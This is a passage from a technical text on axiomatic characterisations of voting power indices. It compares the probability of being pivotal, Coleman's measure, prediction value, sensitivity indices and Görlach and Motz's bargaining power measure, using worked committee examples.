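One could instead give up averaging. Napel and Widgrén mention the widest range of outcomes that a voter's actions could produce, taken over everything the others might do. This needs no distribution, but they point out that in simple games it only separates null voters from everyone else. *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes* (2007) judges a game form, the rules of a game without the players' preferences, by the strategy that offers the fewest different outcomes, and characterises this criterion for two people. In the three-member council, both outcomes are possible whichever way a member votes. The same is true of a null voter when three others decide by majority, so the criterion does not distinguish the council member from the null voter.

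Another way is to rank two rules only when the ranking is the same for every distribution. A voter has at least as much power under $v$ as under $w$ for every distribution exactly when all their swings under $w$ are also swings under $v$. Most pairs of rules can't be ranked this way. For example, a council member's swings under majority rule are the two cases where the other two members disagree, while their only swing under unanimity is the case where both others vote yes. Neither set of swings contains the other, so the two rules can't be ranked.

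Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, develop such comparisons for mechanisms in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. An agent's menu is the set of outcomes the agent could bring about, given what the others report. In a yes-no vote it contains two outcomes if the voter is pivotal and one otherwise, so its expected size is 1 plus the probability of being pivotal. They prove that, if an agent might rank any outcome first, one mechanism never leaves the agent worse off than another exactly when it always offers the agent at least as large a menu. They characterise mechanisms by these menus and do not propose an index. Their ordering also leaves many pairs of mechanisms unranked. For example, a dictatorship maximises freedom by their definition, because no other mechanism gives everyone, including the dictator, at least as much.

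### Yes-no votes with the distribution as an argument

The function that takes a rule and a distribution is easier to characterise. Let $F_i(v, P)$ be voter $i$'s power under rule $v$ when $P$ is the distribution over patterns of votes. The theorem and its proof are original, and they use four axioms:

- **Mixture.** If the votes follow $P$ with probability $\lambda$ and $Q$ otherwise, then $i$'s power is $\lambda F_i(v,P) + (1-\lambda) F_i(v,Q)$.
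- **Locality.** If one pattern of votes is certain, $i$'s power depends only on which outcomes $i$ could bring about while the others vote as they do.
- **Null voter.** A null voter has a power of 0 under every distribution.
- **Dictator.** A dictator has a power of 1 under every distribution.

The only function with these properties is the probability that $i$ is pivotal.

Suppose first that one pattern is certain. The proposal then fails however voter $i$ votes, passes however $i$ votes, or depends on $i$'s vote. A null voter has a power of 0 and can be in either of the first two positions, so by locality any voter in those positions has a power of 0. A dictator has a power of 1 and is always in the third position, so any voter in that position has a power of 1. Hence $i$'s power is 1 if $i$ is pivotal and 0 if not. Every distribution is a mixture of certain patterns, so by the mixture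 axiom $i$'s power under any distribution is the probability that $i$ is pivotal.

Each axiom is necessary, as the following functions show.

| Dropped axiom | Function that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| Mixture | The square of the probability of being pivotal |
| Locality | The Banzhaf index, whatever the distribution |
| Null voter | 1 for everyone |
| Dictator | 0 for everyone |

The proof never combines two rules, so it does not need the transfer axiom or joins and meets. It also works for weighted games alone, because weighted rules can include a dictator or a null voter. Symmetry is not an axiom, and the distribution can treat voters differently.

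#### Measures that violate the mixture axiom

Mixture is the axiom most open to dispute. Suppose half of the proposals before the three-member council are routine and all members vote yes. The other half are contested, and each member votes yes or no independently with equal probability. A member is pivotal with probability 0 on routine proposals and 1/2 on contested ones, which gives 1/4 overall.

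Coleman's power to prevent action, the probability of being decisive given that the proposal passes, is also 0 for routine proposals and 1/2 for contested ones, but it is 1/6 for the mixture. Three quarters of all proposals pass, and one eighth of all proposals pass with the member decisive. Two thirds of the proposals that pass are routine, so routine proposals get more than half the weight in the mixture.

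This is not a flaw in Coleman's measure. To find what share of enacted laws a member could have stopped, one should weight the two kinds of proposal by how many laws each produces. The mixture axiom assumes that the question is about all proposals, including those that fail. That assumption is reasonable for an a priori index, but the axiom does not justify it.

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, defend a similar axiom for a game that begins with a lottery over which of several games to play. If the players learn the result before they act, they behave as if they were playing the chosen game alone, so a player's power in the overall game should be the average of their power in the possible games. The same reasoning works for the council if members know which kind of proposal they are voting on.

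The prediction value of Koster and colleagues is a precedent for treating the distribution as an argument of the index. It is the probability that a proposal passes if voter $i$ votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if $i$ votes no. They prove that four properties, imposed across all distributions at once, determine it uniquely. But it measures how far a vote is evidence of the outcome, so it can be positive for a voter who has no effect on the outcome. Suppose C is a dictator and B is a null voter, and they vote yes independently, each with probability 0.9 on popular proposals and 0.1 on unpopular ones. B's prediction value is 0 for either kind of proposal taken alone. If the two kinds are mixed in equal proportion, B's prediction value is $0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$, because B's vote is evidence of which kind the proposal is, and therefore of how C votes.

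Their consistency axiom is incompatible with sensitivity. It requires the other voters' values to stay the same when a model leaves out one voter, such as an overlooked lobbyist, and accounts for that voter's behaviour only through the probabilities. Suppose a proposal needs the votes of A and C, B has no say, and A always copies B. Without A in the model, the proposal passes exactly when B and C vote yes, so B appears to be pivotal whenever C votes yes. Consistency requires B to have the same value in both models, but in the full model B's vote changes nothing.

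The difference is large in practice. Koster and colleagues estimated the distribution from 2,720 votes in the Dutch parliament between 2008 and 2010. The green party GL, with 7 of the 150 seats, had the second-highest prediction value, 0.468, but a Banzhaf index of 0.089. The Socialists, with 25 seats, had the same prediction value as a party with one seat, because the two parties voted alike every time.

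In Machover's five-voter example, votes never split three to two, so no voter can change the outcome in any pattern that occurs. The prediction value is 2/3, while the four axioms give 0, which correctly measures what one voter could change. Anyone who finds 0 unacceptable has to give up mixture or locality.

*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel 2021) gives axioms for how a policymaker behind a veil of ignorance ranks combinations of a game form and information about how people behave in it. The axioms lead to mutual information, which measures in bits how much the players' strategies reveal about their outcomes. If each voter decides between yes and no by tossing a fair coin, a dictator's vote gives one bit of information about the result and a council member's gives about 0.19. Mutual information violates the mixture axiom because it is zero when the votes are certain. A dictator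 who is certain to vote yes scores 0, as does one certain to vote no, but an even mixture of the two scores one bit.

### Three or more candidates

With three candidates, the four axioms no longer determine the index. Suppose locality now lets a voter's power under a given list of rankings depend on their own ranking and on the winner that each of their six possible rankings would produce. The winner can depend on one voter's ranking in $3^6 = 729$ ways. The null voter axiom settles the three in which the winner never changes, and the dictator axiom settles the one in which the voter's favourite always wins, but the axioms do not settle the other 725.

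All three sensitivity measures fit into this gap: the share of a voter's ranking changes that alter the winner, whether any change alters the winner, and the number of other winners the voter can bring about. When scaled so that a dictator has 1, each satisfies the four axioms for every distribution, yet they give different results for the hiring committee under plurality.

Braham and Holler's objection to preferences suggests a stricter locality axiom, under which power would depend only on the set of winners within the voter's reach. This would exclude the share of changes, the measure that Kurz and colleagues chose. The two remaining measures both satisfy the axiom. When two of three winners are within reach, one measure gives 1 and the other 1/2, and the axiom would allow any other value too.

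One more axiom would determine the index. For instance, requiring each additional winner within reach to add the same amount gives the number of winners within reach. This axiom is not obviously right, because a second candidate who is almost a copy of the first would add as much as a real alternative.

#### Making the change explicit

A cleaner way to extend the theorem, also original, is to make the change in a voter's ranking an input to the index, since sensitivity is the response to a change. The distribution then ranges over pairs, each consisting of a list of rankings and a new ranking for voter $i$. The mixture axiom is unchanged. If one pair is certain, power may depend only on the winners before and after the change. A null voter has power 0, and a dictator whose favourite changes has power 1.

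These axioms imply that $i$'s power is the probability that the change alters the winner. If the winner stays the same, say $a$, the voter is in the same position as a null voter in a committee that elects $a$, so its power is 0. If the winner changes from $a$ to $b$, the voter is in the same position as a dictator whose favourite changes from $a$ to $b$, so its power is 1. The mixture axiom again extends the result to all other distributions.

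When the new ranking is a random draw from the others, this is the index of Kurz and colleagues in its plain probability form, for every distribution of preferences. The theorem also holds separately for weighted committees under plurality, Borda or Copeland, since each class contains dictators and null voters. It requires someone to specify a second distribution, over changes. The two other measures do not fit this characterisation because they measure what the best-chosen change could achieve, and the best change depends on the rule.

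#### Borrowing the other players' preferences

Görlach and Motz choose the changes differently, and their theorem is the nearest published thing to a solution. They consider any bargaining game with a conflict of interest and hold the players' actual preferences fixed. Player $i$'s power compares the outcome with what would happen if $i$ had the utility function $u'$ of another player:

$$\frac{u_i(\text{actual outcome}) - u_i(\text{outcome if } i \text{ had } u')}{u_i(\text{outcome if all had } u_i) - u_i(\text{outcome if all had } u')}.$$

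The measure averages this fraction over the other players' utility functions, leaving out any for which the denominator is zero. It is the only measure that satisfies five axioms. The first is the lottery axiom. The second gives a null player a power of 0, and the third gives a power of 1 to a player whose influence equals that of all players together. The fourth requires that adding hypothetical preferences that no player has makes no difference. The fifth requires power to be inversely proportional to the size of the preference change that produces a given effect.

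They illustrate the advantage over measures based on small changes with two players who bargain over a point on a line. Player 1 wants 1, player 2 wants 2, and the status quo is 2.5. Player 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 1.5, the lowest point that player 2 accepts. A slight change in player 1's ideal point leaves the offer at 1.5, so a measure based on small changes gives player 1 no power. If player 1 wanted 2, however, the outcome would be 2, so the formula gives player 1 a power of 1/2.

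The distribution enters only if one averages this measure over possible preferences, and with suitable distributions Görlach and Motz recover both classical indices. Their theorem therefore does for given preferences what the open problem asks for. But it does not cover unanimous votes, which a power index has to include in its average.

Applying the formula to the hiring committee shows a further difficulty (the calculation is original). Let the group of six rank the candidates abc and the group of three bca. The group of five ranks them cba and values c at 1, b at 1/2 and a at 0. Under plurality with sincere voting, a wins. If the group of five had the preferences of the group of six, a would still win, and the fraction is 0. If it had those of the group of three, b would win, which it actually values at 1/2, and the fraction is $(0 - \tfrac12)/(1 - \tfrac12) = -1$. The average is $-1/2$.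 It is negative because sincere voting hurts the group of five, but that does not mean the group lacks influence.

Basteck and Lojkine object that the measure depends on how strongly players prefer one outcome to another. They add that it cannot measure power in a single-player game, because it draws the changes from other players' preferences.

### A potential for every distribution

The 2021 theorem of Kurz and colleagues uses an average potential, which fixes one voter's ranking at each possibility in turn. This potential fails when rankings are correlated, because the fixed ranking then gives information about the other voters' rankings. The solution, which is original, is to make the distribution an argument of the potential and update that distribution on the fixed ranking.

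Let $\Gamma$ be a committee, $P$ a distribution over lists of rankings, and $P_\pi$ the distribution of the other voters' rankings given that voter $i$ has ranking $\pi$. Require that

$$\psi_i(\Gamma, P) = Q(\Gamma, P) - \sum_\pi P(R_i = \pi)\; Q\big(\Gamma^{-i}_\pi, P_\pi\big),$$

leaving out rankings that $i$ never has. Require also that the voters' indices add up to total sensitivity $X(\Gamma, P)$, the sum over all voters of the probability that a random change in their ranking alters the winner.

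The sensitivity index satisfies both conditions, with $Q = X$, for the same reason as under impartial culture. With updating, averaging over $i$'s ranking again leaves the other voters' total sensitivity unchanged, so the total drops by exactly $i$'s own sensitivity.

When three voters decide by unanimity and the common probability of a yes vote is uniform, total power is 1. If A votes yes, B and C each vote yes with probability 2/3, so each is pivotal with probability 2/3 and their total power is 4/3. If A votes no, B and C have no power. The average of these two totals is 2/3, which is 1/3 less than the original total, and this difference is A's Shapley-Shubik index.

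The same holds with three candidates. In the hiring committee with plurality rule and the impartial anonymous culture, total power is 19/14. Fixing the ranking of the group of six and updating the preference distribution leaves the other two groups with 11/28 each. Total power therefore drops by 4/7, which is the index of the group of six.

#### The induction

Adding up the first condition over all $n$ voters gives

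$$Q(\Gamma, P) = \frac1n\Big[X(\Gamma, P) + \sum_i \sum_\pi P(R_i = \pi)\, Q\big(\Gamma^{-i}_\pi, P_\pi\big)\Big].$$

As in the original theorem, this determines $Q$, and therefore $\psi$, one voter at a time. In the unanimity example, $Q$ is 1 for a single voter who decides. For B and C after A votes yes, $Q$ is $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac43 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac23\big) = \tfrac43$, and for all three voters it is $\tfrac13(1 + 3 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac43) = 1$, as expected.

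A committee without voters still has a winner, and $Q$ might assign different numbers to different winners. Subtracting the expected value of that number from $Q$ for every committee does not change any voter's power, because averaging over voter $i$'s ranking leaves the expectation unchanged. We can therefore set $Q$ to zero for committees without voters.

The class of distributions must also contain every distribution that results from updating on one voter's ranking. Under impartial culture, learning one ranking does not change the distribution of the others, so the original theorem could leave the distribution out of its notation. Updating the impartial anonymous culture gives a different distribution, as the unanimity example shows, so no theorem of this kind can hold for that culture alone. The class of exchangeable distributions is closed under updating, since the remaining voters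 are still interchangeable.

#### Does the total give away the answer?

The condition on the total is nearly circular, like the one in the original theorem. The potential does not fix this, because every index that averages a local measure $d_i$ has a potential, namely its own total. One could characterise the any-change measure or the number of winners within reach in the same way, by prescribing its total instead, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one measure of sensitivity to another.

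The total swings axiom for the Banzhaf index has the same fault, though it is slightly milder. Counting every swing once and dividing by $2^{n-1}$ already weights all patterns equally. The fault is milder because one can count swings without any notion of power or probability, and someone might care about their number as a sign of how responsive a rule is. With an arbitrary distribution, however, one cannot write down the total without first specifying how likely each list is and what counts as a difference.

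A different axiom avoids the total. Require that for any two voters $i$ and $j$, voter $j$'s power equals its expected value after one learns $i$'s ranking:

$$\psi_j(\Gamma, P) = \sum_\pi P(R_i = \pi)\; \psi_j\big(\Gamma^{-i}_\pi, P_\pi\big).$$

Applying this axiom to each of the other voters in turn leaves $j$ alone in a committee. In a yes-no vote, the outcome is then either already settled or up to $j$. If $j$'s power is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, then $j$'s power in the full committee must be the probability that $j$ is pivotal there. This second proof of the yes-no theorem is also original. When each voter tosses a fair coin, the axiom reduces to the Banzhaf index's consistency condition, which averages $j$'s power when another voter is certain to vote yes and when that voter is certain to vote no.

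Coleman's power to prevent violates it. A council member's power to prevent is 1/2 with fair coins. It is 1/3 if another member is known to vote yes and 1 if that member is known to vote no. The average of these two values is 2/3, not 1/2.

With three or more candidates, the axiom reduces every committee to committees with one voter, where a given rule determines the winner from that voter's ranking. Determining how much influence such a voter has is the same problem that researchers on freedom of choice study for a person facing a set of options.

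### What a solution would need

A solution to the general problem should first specify the index's inputs. For yes-no votes, a voting rule and a preference distribution are enough. With more candidates, the index also needs either a distribution of changes or a rule for valuing sets of winners. A theorem does not solve the problem if it leaves this choice implicit in an axiom about totals.

The axioms should hold for correlated preferences, and for two candidates they should give the probability of being pivotal. They should also imply answers to substantive questions on which people can disagree, such as whether a voter's power may depend on their own ranking and whether near-identical candidates count as separate options. An axiom that implies an answer to either question is more useful than one that a reader can check only by computing the index.

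The theorem should also apply to real committees. Arguments that fix rankings one at a time require the axioms to hold even for rules that no committee would adopt. The theorem with explicit changes avoids this, but it takes the distribution of changes as given. No published theorem derives that distribution from axioms about committees. The only published theorem that doesn't need the distribution, by Görlach and Motz, uses the other players' preferences instead.
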